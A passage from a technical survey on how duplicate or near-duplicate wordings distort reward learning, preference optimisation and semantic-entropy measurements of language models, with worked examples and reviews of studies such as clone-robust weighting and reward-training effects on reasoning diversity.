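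The same paper reports simulations with a 60 percent majority and a base policy that produces the majority's favorite category 80 percent of the time. Policies trained on pairs almost always produced the majority's favorite, but those trained on longer lists almost always produced the minority's. DPO failed in the same way as separate reward learning because the two have the same optimum here. The majority's favorite almost disappeared partly because the simulated penalty loses influence as the dataset grows, which is like lowering β toward zero. With a fixed β, the majority's share falls but doesn't vanish.

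### Best choices and full rankings

Developers sometimes collect rankings of more than two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a loss for such rankings that the developers of the early chatbots Starling 7B and 34B used. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also fits a reward model to rankings. Both use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices, first of the best response on the list, then of the best of the rest, and so on.

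Full rankings correct the three-response example. People who want risotto rank both of its wordings above leftovers, and the Plackett–Luce fit gives risotto a reward ln 2 (0.69) higher. But duplicates can then cause the opposite error. Suppose only 40 percent of people want risotto, and the list has four wordings for it and one for leftovers. The fit puts risotto slightly ahead, although most people prefer leftovers. This happens because Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person who wants risotto picks it over leftovers four times, but a person who wants leftovers picks them over risotto only once.

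Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from long lists into pairs, but warn that this may have flaws too. The conversion fails if annotators mark only their favorite. In the three-response example, 60 of every 100 annotators pick a risotto wording, which gives risotto 60 wins over leftovers. The other 40 pick leftovers, which beat two risotto wordings each time, for 80 wins. The learned reward for leftovers is therefore again higher by ln(4/3). Full rankings give risotto 120 wins and leftovers 80, the correct ratio of 60 to 40, so converting full rankings into pairs avoids the problem in this population. Developers often convert rankings this way, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

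### Four answers about Oppenheimer

To test whether the same error occurs in real reward models, Xu and colleagues trained versions of PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 supplied short answers, and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the annotators, and was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent.

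The two training sets had 800 queries each. In one, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time in both sets.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the annotator's choice about 70 percent of the time. The model trained on lists of four was right less than half the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

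This reversal follows from the same arithmetic as the dinner example. If three GPT-4 answers evenly split 70 percent of the choices, each gets about 23 percent, less than the single GPT-3.5 answer's 30 percent. Under IIA, annotators who pick GPT-4 in 70 percent of pairs should have picked one of its three answers 87.5 percent of the time when shown all four.

The main experiment used one question, though the researchers report similar results for others. They built the three-to-one imbalance into every list, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real training data are this lopsided.

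### When the policy's own probability is the reward

Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims for a language model that reflects the range of people's preferences, so if 60 percent of people prefer risotto, the model should suggest it 60 percent of the time. The method uses a response's log-probability, ln π(y), as its reward. The predicted chance that an annotator picks a response from a list is then that response's probability under the policy divided by the total probability of the listed responses. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the base policy, but its influence fades as the amount of data grows.

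Suppose annotators compare one risotto wording with one leftovers wording at a time, and 60 percent pick risotto. To match this, the policy has to make each risotto wording 1.5 times as likely as each leftovers wording. If risotto has 10 wordings and leftovers have n, and all wordings of a dish are equally likely, risotto's total share is

10 · 1.5 / (10 · 1.5 + n) = 15/(15 + n).

That is 60 percent if leftovers also have 10 wordings, 13 percent if they have 100, and 1.5 percent if they have 1,000.

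The learned reward is correct here, since risotto's is higher by ln(3/2). The problem comes from using a Boltzmann policy at β = 1 with no base policy, so each wording adds its full weight. DPO avoids this by dividing each response's probability by its probability under the base policy. With the same comparisons and β = 1, if the base policy gives risotto 80 percent and the alternative 20 percent, DPO gives risotto 86 percent regardless of the number of wordings.

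Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fails in the same way. SLiC penalizes the policy unless the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a set margin. The problem may extend to SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the base policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives SimPO from a reward equal to α·ln π(y) plus a constant. With that reward, the policy is again a Boltzmann policy with no base policy, so the number of wordings matters. In practice, SimPO also divides the log-probability by the response's length, which changes the size of the effect.

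Xu and colleagues infer that inclusive learning and SLiC favor long answers. They imagine one idea that takes about ten words to express and another that takes about a thousand. The long idea has far more equivalent wordings, so the policy would tend to express it even if 60 percent of people prefer the short one. They didn't test this on a language model. They assume that training raises the probability of every wording of an idea equally, including the many that no annotator saw, and a real network may not generalize so evenly.

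### Pairs and average win rates

Duplicates did not distort ordinary reward learning from pairs in the population with two tastes, because a single number, 60 percent, describes every comparison between the two dishes, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit it exactly. When people disagree about three or more kinds of response, duplicates can cause errors even with pairs.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain this with a link between reward learning and voting. A response's average win rate is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the set, where a comparison with itself counts as one half. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards r satisfy

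average win rate of x = average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ·r(x),

where σ(t) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of t. The last term comes from a small penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the rewards finite. (This λ has nothing to do with the nest parameter.) The right side rises with r(x), so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rates.

The Borda count ranks candidates in an election the same way. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation without the penalty to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking tournament players.

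The Borda count is sensitive to duplicates. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting rules should satisfy independence of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Removing one clone should not affect whether a given outsider wins, and if a clone would have won, one of the remaining clones should win.

Suppose annotators prefer risotto to leftovers 60 percent of the time, risotto to pizza 55 percent, and leftovers to pizza 70 percent. The table shows the sum of each response's win rates against the others, first with one wording for pizza and then with two. When the two pizza wordings are compared with each other, each wins half the time.

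| Response | Against risotto | Against leftovers | Against pizza | Total with one pizza wording | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risotto | – | 60% | 55% | 1.15 | 1.70 |
| Leftovers | 40% | – | 70% | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Pizza | 45% | 30% | – | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Risotto leads at first, but leftovers lead after someone adds "Get a pizza delivered" to options that already include "Order a pizza." Nobody has changed their mind, and most people still prefer risotto to each of the other dishes. Leftovers gain because they do best against pizza, and there are now two pizza options instead of one. Extra wordings gave an advantage to their own meaning in earlier sections, but here they change the order of two other meanings.

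Without the penalty, risotto's fitted reward falls from 0.07 above leftovers' to 0.10 below it. Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can magnify such small errors. If the base policy suggests both dishes equally often, a KL-penalized policy at β = 0.1 suggests risotto twice as often as leftovers before the change, and leftovers 2.8 times as often as risotto after it.

### Why people have to disagree

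These win rates can't come from a population that shares one set of Bradley–Terry rewards. Risotto beats leftovers 60 percent of the time, so its reward would have to be 0.41 higher. Leftovers beat pizza 70 percent of the time, so their reward would have to be 0.85 higher than pizza's. Risotto's reward would then be 1.25 higher than pizza's, and it would beat pizza 78 percent of the time, but it does so only 55 percent of the time.

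A mixed population produces the numbers easily:

- 30 percent rank risotto first, then leftovers, then pizza.
- 30 percent rank pizza first, then risotto, then leftovers.
- 25 percent rank leftovers first, then risotto, then pizza.
- 15 percent rank leftovers first, then pizza, then risotto.

If everyone's choices did follow one set of rewards, a response with a higher reward would be more likely to be chosen over any given alternative, so adding clones could not reverse the order of two responses. With enough comparisons and a negligible penalty, the fit would recover the true rewards, and adding comparisons with a clone would not change them.

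This defense also requires a reward model that can represent the true rewards. A real reward model scores all responses with shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward linear in a fixed set of features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The fit gives more weight to differences that appear in many comparisons and may get a rarer one wrong. Duplicates affect which differences are common, so they could affect the learned rewards even when all annotators agree.

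### Extra wordings and extra samples

In a real dataset, a meaning's influence on the rewards depends on how often annotators see it. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score relative to the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. In the dinner example, leftovers overtake risotto once pizza makes up more than 40 percent of that distribution. The effect is the same whether pizza has many wordings or the language model keeps producing the same one.

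If a language model suggests pizza a third of the time, spreading that third over a hundred wordings doesn't change the other dishes' scores, for the same reason that a KL penalty removes the duplicate bonus. But if developers delete exact repeats and have annotators compare each remaining text equally often, the number of wordings matters again, as it does when they delete repeats from a base policy's training data.

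Some developers have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Risotto would then rank first whether pizza has one wording or two, because it wins both of its contests in the first case and all three in the second.

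The Copeland rule gives no such protection when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 64 percent of a population prefers response a to b, 64 percent prefers b to c, and 55 percent prefers c to a. Procaccia and colleagues use a population like this to prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to clones. Response a has the highest average win rate, but adding a copy of c puts b first. Under the Copeland rule, the three responses tie with one win each, and adding a copy of c gives b a second win and the lead.

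### Weighting responses by their uniqueness

Procaccia and colleagues adapt Tideman's criterion to text, where duplicates are rarely exact. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by using a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They call a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one barely changes the fitted rewards, and the two responses get nearly the same reward. The criterion assumes that the data match people's true win rates.

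Exact clones are easy to handle because developers can merge their data before training. Near-clones need a correction that changes gradually with distance. The proposed method weights each response by the share of the space in its Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. It then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by the weights of both responses.

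One illustration places responses at three corners of a square. The middle response has a weight of 0.25, and the outer two have 0.375 each. Adding a near-clone a tenth of a side away from one of the outer two reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the near-clone 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not far above the original 0.375, and the weights of the other two responses fall only slightly.

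The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. If each of the three dinner suggestions has a weight of one third, the two pizza wordings share pizza's third, and risotto keeps its lead. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if people's rewards change gradually across the space. Their bound on the change in reward shrinks with the square root of the distance between the clone and the original. The bound is looser when the penalty λ is small or a response has very little weight.

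However, robustness to clones doesn't make the weights neutral. If pizza lies in an empty part of the space and gets a weight above 0.4, leftovers lead even with only one wording of pizza. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as close, even though they no longer have to identify duplicates.

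Two other papers study clone-robust weights more generally. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which is mainly about combining AI benchmarks, sets out axioms for such weights, one of which requires a cluster's total weight to stay about the same when it gains near-copies. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) builds weights from distances alone, without needing the boundaries of a space to be defined. It connects all items within a given radius of each other and divides the weight among groups of equivalent items. Near-clones are equivalent for most radii, so adding one has little effect.

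None of these weights can recover the population's average reward, because choices between pairs don't contain enough information. Procaccia and colleagues show this with two populations that both choose a over b a third of the time. In one, everyone gives b a reward 0.69 higher than a's. In the other, half the people like b enormously more, and the rest slightly prefer a, so the average reward gap can be arbitrarily large.

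### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried their method on descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three groups of annotators:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

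They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The second also included descriptions that focused on restaurants, as near-clones of the ones about food.

If the simulated annotators always followed these tastes, romance would beat art 70 percent of the time, art would beat food 70 percent of the time, and food would beat romance 60 percent of the time. Adding up each topic's win rates would put romance first with 1.1, ahead of art with 1.0. Counting restaurants as a second food topic would put art ahead of romance, 1.7 to 1.5.

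The trained reward models followed this pattern. On average over 20 runs, a small neural network trained with the standard loss gave romance the highest reward when the restaurant descriptions were left out and art the highest reward when they were included. With the weighted loss, the average rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same.

The weights came from comparing 100,000 random points with the responses' embeddings. The researchers first drew the points from a cube, but noted that much of the cube may not correspond to sensible answers. A second version, with points closer to the real responses, gave similar results.

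This demonstration uses a case designed to go wrong. The researchers caution that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such distinct groups, and that their study doesn't show how common clones are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in real datasets a response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first and comparing the groups, though the groups could be near-clones of each other.

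### Learning which tastes go together

The weighted method still uses the Bradley–Terry model and only changes how much each comparison counts. The correlated probit model of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues drops IIA instead. It can match the 30, 30 and 40 percent split in the first example and still rank risotto above leftovers, if the noise on the two risotto wordings is almost identical. A model with independent noise can match the same three shares while ranking leftovers first. Choices between pairs can distinguish the two models, because only the correlated model predicts that people usually choose risotto over leftovers when offered one of each.

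Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model on ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and movies. Given a person's ranking of four items, the model predicted which of two others that person would prefer. In simulated data where all items were equally good on average but tastes were strongly correlated, it was right 79 percent of the time, while an ordinary logit model did no better than chance.

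The gains on real data were small. On a set of sushi rankings where every person ranked every item, the correlated model reached 68 percent and the logit model 66. On the jokes, both reached 61 percent. The researchers explain that some items in these datasets were much more popular than others, a pattern that a logit model can already learn.

The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. The logit model's best menu of two consisted of fatty tuna and regular tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The correlated model's menu replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who like tuna less. The correlated model also identified near-duplicates that had not been labeled as such. For example, it estimated a correlation of 0.57 between people's tastes for the two *Kill Bill* movies.

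The number of comparisons needed to learn a separate correlation for every pair of items grows with the square of the number of items. Collecting that many is feasible for a sushi menu, but a chatbot keeps producing responses that no annotator has seen, so a reward model would have to infer correlations from the text. In the closest test, which used text embeddings to represent movies, the correlated model had the same median accuracy as the logit model in all six versions.

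## Grouping responses by meaning and measuring how models spread probability

Researchers need to tell which responses mean the same thing, both to correct for duplicates and to measure how much probability a trained model gives each meaning. Automatic methods now do this, and they usually agree with human judgment on short factual answers. Longer answers are harder to group, and the result depends on how fine the groups are. These measurements show that training for correct answers narrows the range of approaches a model takes, as well as its choice of words. They don't yet show whether meanings with more wordings gain probability, as the formula predicts for a Boltzmann policy without a base policy.

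### Two-way entailment

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups a language model's answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, to help judge when to trust them. A model that names a different city each time it answers the same question is probably guessing, but switching between "Paris" and "It's Paris" isn't a sign of guessing.

They sample several answers to the same question and test pairs of them for entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Answers that entail each other go into the same class, and the probability of a class m is the sum over its wordings:

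P(m | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over the wordings y in m.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Grouping the first two answers into one class gives Paris a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome," no two answers would share a meaning, and the entropy would stay at 0.94. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over classes semantic entropy, which is the H(P) of the earlier sections.

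A smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, tests for entailment. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing by itself. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the test was correct 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a given passage.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to test entailment between sentence-length answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, a correct answer ranked as more certain than an incorrect one 79 percent of the time with semantic entropy and 69 percent of the time with entropy over wordings.

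### Estimating a meaning's share from samples

Researchers estimate class probabilities from samples, either by counting the samples in each class or by adding up the probabilities of the wordings that appear. The second method underestimates the probability of meanings with many wordings.

Suppose a model suggests risotto half the time, always in the same words, and leftovers half the time, in 20 equally likely wordings. On average, ten samples will contain four or five different wordings for leftovers, each with a probability of 2.5 percent. Adding these probabilities gives leftovers about 11 percent, against 50 percent for risotto. Rescaling the two totals to sum to 100 percent gives leftovers 18 percent. This underestimate could hide the effect that duplicates are supposed to have.

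The main method of Farquhar and colleagues also adds up scores, but it uses the average log-probability per token so that long answers still carry weight. The resulting sums are no longer the probabilities the model gives to whole answers. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, they count how many samples have each meaning, which detected errors about as well. Counting is also the better way to estimate a meaning's share of the probability, because it is right on average however many wordings there are. But it needs many samples. If the true share is 50 percent, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 4 points with 128.

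### Similarity scores and trained judges

Comparing embeddings tests for equivalence with less computation. Two texts count as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a method for detecting false statements in model output, applies this test to single words and adds up the estimated probabilities of all words whose similarity to a given word is at least 0.9.

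The resulting sums don't necessarily form a probability distribution, because words can share neighbors. For example, if three words each have a probability of one third, and the second is similar to both of the others but those two aren't similar to each other, the sums are 67, 100 and 67 percent.

A developer can also train a classifier to recognize equivalent responses, as in DARLING, a training method that the next section covers. Another option is to ask a large language model. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to decide whether two steps in a mathematical solution were equivalent. Two annotators checked 100 of its decisions and found five errors. In validation checks, its agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

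These accuracy figures describe single comparisons, and errors add up over a large sample. Suppose a model produces 128 different wordings of one meaning, and the judge compares each with the first. If it wrongly decides that 5 percent of them differ in meaning, about six wordings are left out of the class and may look like new meanings.

Some measurements don't need classes. Besides checking whether two answers coincide, Skobelev and colleagues score how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test on programming problems, they based this score on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. They divided each model's average similarity by that of human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied their programs more than people did and others less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved both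 the low and the high ratios toward 1.

Someone still has to choose the similarity score. The human solutions in this test were all correct, so a score based on what a program does, rather than how it is built, would have treated solutions to the same problem as nearly identical.

### Chains of similar answers

If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This property, called transitivity, allows a set of responses to be divided into classes that don't overlap. Embedding similarity is not transitive. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, two embeddings match if the angle between them is at most 26 degrees. In a chain of four responses where each matches the next, the first and last can be 78 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.22. A program that joins every matching pair would still put all four in one class.

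Two-way entailment is transitive in logic, but a classifier's judgments of it may not be. Kuhn and colleagues assume they are, and so do Farquhar and colleagues, who compare each new answer with only the first member of each existing class. This takes fewer comparisons, but when the assumption fails, the classes depend on the order of the answers.

The problem is easy to see with a looser test that Farquhar and colleagues use for biographies, because DeBERTa sometimes missed real equivalences. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Consider "Put leftovers in a risotto," which entails both plain suggestions. Suppose a model gives 40 percent of its probability to plain risotto, 40 percent to plain leftovers and 20 percent to the combination. The looser test produces one of three results:

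- If the combination comes first, all three suggestions join its class, which gets 100 percent.
- If plain risotto comes first, the combination joins it, and the split is 60 percent for risotto and 40 for leftovers.
- If plain leftovers come first, the split is 40 to 60.

The strict test puts the combination in its own class, so the split stays at 40, 40 and 20. Requiring a new answer to match every member of a class would also prevent the first result, but the looser test could still group the combination with either plain suggestion.

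### How fine should the classes be?

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on why someone asked. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998." The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so their method put the two answers in different classes and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error. In another example, it treated "the industrial sector" and "the heavy industrial sector" as equivalent, although the second is more specific.

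Entailment also ignores differences that don't affect whether a statement is true. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) relates paraphrases to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's idea that two expressions can refer to the same thing but present it differently. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a reader may not know that. Tone and emphasis can also matter as much as the facts. A curt rejection letter and a kind one may report the same decision, but someone who asked for help writing a kind letter would not accept the curt one.

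Strict entailment is less useful for longer answers. If a biography could include or omit each of ten facts, there would be 1,024 combinations, and no two would entail each other. Almost every sampled biography would then form its own class. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question several times. They then compare those short answers. This works for checking facts, but it doesn't give the probability of a biography's overall message.

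Even for short answers, the level of detail changes the result. Suppose a model suggests leftovers with probability 40 percent, mushroom risotto with 24, pea risotto with 18 and pilaf with 18:

| Classes | Most likely class | Entropy over classes | Leftovers' share if all classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recipe separately | Leftovers, 40% | 1.33 | 25% |
| Risotto, pilaf, leftovers | Risotto, 42% | 1.04 | 33% |
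| Cook something new, eat leftovers | Cook something new, 60% | 0.67 | 50% |

The model is the same in every row. Leftovers are its most probable suggestion when each recipe counts separately, but not when the two risottos count as one. Someone who wants to make every meaning equally probable would raise or lower the probability of leftovers depending on the row.

### Paraphrases with different information

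A model can give different probabilities to two wordings with the same meaning. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) assume that paraphrases in the same language should get roughly equal scores, where a score is the model's average log-probability per token or character. They treat large differences as a problem for comparing models across languages.

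*Apples to Apples?* (2026) disputes this assumption because paraphrases rarely carry exactly the same information. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may also be about whether a board is available or playing is allowed. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may not be fully equivalent. The paper concludes that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give paraphrases more similar probabilities than it gives a sentence and its translation.

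It also shows that differences in wording can average out. It used two independent German translations of the same English texts to compare how well English-trained and German-trained models predicted the text in their own language. The ranking of the two languages was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but settled with about 500, even when the researchers always chose the more probable German version of each sentence or always chose the less probable one.

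The probabilities of the wordings in a class can be added up even when they are unequal, but the number of wordings can then overstate how much a policy gains from duplicates. The bonus of β·ln n assumes that all n wordings are equally likely. If one of 20 wordings has 90 percent of the class's probability and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy within the class is 0.62, compared with ln 20, or 3.00, for equally likely wordings. The entropy bonus is therefore about a fifth as large.

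### Surface form competition

An earlier debate about synonyms began with how researchers score language models on multiple-choice tests. They often compute the probability a model gives to each listed answer and treat the most probable one as its choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argue in *Surface Form Competition* that this method underestimates what models know. Asked what someone could use to submerge themselves in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub." If the correct option is "whirlpool bath," that phrase may get less probability than a wrong option such as "puddle."

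Having many wordings is a disadvantage here, but it is predicted to be an advantage under a Boltzmann policy without a base policy. The synonyms share a fixed total probability for bathing, so each additional one leaves less for "whirlpool bath." Surface form competition would therefore be evidence that ordinary language models divide a meaning's probability among its wordings, as a faithful base policy should.

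Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is." Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely and "puddle" only 10 times, so the corrected score favors "whirlpool bath," the right answer.

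They tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It was the best scoring method, or tied for best, on 63 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33 to 58 percent. But on another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Many correct answers in that set were stock phrases, which the correction penalizes for being common.

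These gains don't prove that synonyms caused the original errors, because the correction also removes a model's general preference for common phrases. The researchers tried to isolate the cause in a second experiment. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They put each reason first and compared how likely it made the words "the bar closed," instead of comparing the probabilities of the two reasons. The model scores the same words both times, so no synonyms compete.

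Holtzman and colleagues conclude that uncorrected scoring was less accurate mainly because of surface form competition, but their results support this only weakly. Across the eight models, reversing the order raised the average accuracy of uncorrected scoring by 0.7 percentage points, with gains for four models and losses for three. The correction raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. Reversed sentences can sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit of reversing. If it didn't, most of the correction's gain must have another cause.

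The bar example shows how much wording can matter. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the second reason roughly 55 times less likely. When the reason came first, GPT-3 gave "the bar closed" about the same probability with either wording.

### How much could synonyms change?

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a limit on the effect that doesn't require a list of synonyms. If the listed answers have a total probability of L, their unlisted synonyms can have at most 1 − L. Synonyms therefore can't change the model's choice if

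1 − L < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle," that meaning would have just 0.45, which is still less than 0.55. A large remainder means that synonyms could have changed the choice, but not that they did, because the remainder may belong to unrelated text.

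Showing the model the answer choices, along with one or two solved examples, shrinks the remainder. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. When the models trained to follow instructions were given two solved examples, synonyms could have changed their choice on at most 5 percent of the questions in any set.

Greater probability on the listed answer choices didn't always make a model more accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the rank correlations between this probability and accuracy across prompts were 1.00 and 0.98 for the two strongest models. For two models trained only to predict text, the correlation was −0.84, so prompts that put more probability on the choices tended to produce lower accuracy. Showing the choices indicates which phrases are allowed, but not which one is right. On average, including the question raised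 the probability on the choices by only 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by 12.

Holtzman and colleagues' correction always helped when the prompt left out the answer choices, but it generally made the strongest models less accurate when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues explain that dividing by an answer's general probability creates a new kind of competition, because an answer that fits many questions gets a low score on each. They expected such corrections to become less useful as more models learned to follow instructions.

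Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither tested how reward training changes the probability of each meaning. Later studies have mostly sampled a model's own answers and grouped them by meaning, instead of scoring listed answers. This avoids competition between listed and unlisted wordings, but the results depend on how accurate the grouping is.

### Reasoning models after reward training

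Saha and colleagues measured how the meanings of a model's responses change during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that an automatic check finds correct. Earlier studies had found that this training makes responses less varied. That loss of variety might be harmless if models only settled on particular variable names and phrases, so the researchers measured changes in wording separately from changes in mathematical approach.

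Several leading language models wrote about 20,000 solutions with correct final answers to 235 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A language model split the solutions into steps, and gpt-oss-120b merged equivalent steps to produce a tree for each problem. Each tree branches where solutions take different approaches.

At each branch, the researchers compared two pairs of continuations, one with the same meaning but different wording and the other with different meanings. They turned each continuation's average log-probability per token into a share within its pair and computed the entropy, which is lower when the model prefers one continuation more strongly. For example, average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.9 give shares of 60 and 40 percent and an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. Because the shares use per-token averages,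 they differ from the model's actual chances of writing each continuation. If both continuations in this example were 100 tokens long, the first would be e⁴⁰ times as likely as the second.

This comparison covered four model families and about 2,500 branch points. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the researchers trained a model on a stronger model's solutions and then trained that same model with rewards. For the other two families, they compared separate models that had received one kind of training or the other. The reward-trained models had stronger preferences between meanings in all four families. They also had stronger preferences between wordings in three families, with no significant change in the fourth. Preferences between meanings changed more than preferences between wordings in three of the four families, though for Qwen3-8B the difference between the two changes was not significant.

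To see what the models actually write, Saha and colleagues also sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions. The table shows how the averages changed after reward training:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common meaning | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Entropy over meanings | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of different meanings | −2.25 | −7.97 |

Grouping errors could explain part of the drop in the number of meanings. The more a model varies its wording, the more chances the judge has to mistake a paraphrase for a new approach. If reward training made the wording more uniform, the judge would make fewer of these errors, and the count of meanings would fall even if the model used the same approaches as before.

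Mazes avoid this problem because a model can express each move in only one way. Saha and colleagues trained two models to solve mazes and found that reward training narrowed their routes as well. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the squares it visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81. Some of this drop came from making fewer illegal moves, so the researchers blocked illegal moves for both versions of the model on 500 mazes. Without the block, the reward-trained version solved 13 percent of the mazes and the earlier version solved 8 percent. With the block, they solved 39 percent and 63 percent, respectively. The reward-trained version had learned to avoid walls but had also become less likely to try other legal routes.

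Reward training also had benefits that the diversity measures don't capture. At dead ends, the average probability that Qwen3-8B gave to turning back rose from under 1 percent to 15 percent. In mathematics, all four reward-trained models recovered more often after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a solution.

A Boltzmann policy with a KL penalty would also narrow its range of approaches somewhat. Suppose the base policy uses two approaches equally often, and one gives a correct answer 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by at most 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, even as β approaches zero, so the split goes no further than 60 to 40. A greater imbalance would mean that training had not reached the optimal policy or had optimized a different objective. Checking for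 this requires each approach's success rate and its probability before and after training.

Testing whether the number of wordings matters requires a different experiment, because narrowing alone doesn't show whether the approaches that gained had more paraphrases. Researchers could choose a prompt with two equally rewarded meanings, allow 3 wordings for one and 20 for the other, and start from a model that gives each meaning half the probability. After training to the optimum, the meaning with 3 wordings should have 13 percent of the probability under an entropy bonus and 50 percent under a KL penalty. With 128 samples, the standard error is at most about 4 percentage points, so one prompt could be enough to distinguish the two predictions.

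## Training and sampling methods that count meanings

The experiment with 3 and 20 wordings assumes that training reaches its optimum, but in practice it often doesn't. Some language models settle on one of two equally good answers, even though the formula for a KL-penalized policy would keep both. To prevent this, researchers have developed training methods that give rare answers extra reward. These methods can balance meanings if they measure how common each meaning is, but if they measure how common each exact string is, meanings with many wordings can gain an advantage again.

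### Does training reach the Boltzmann policy?

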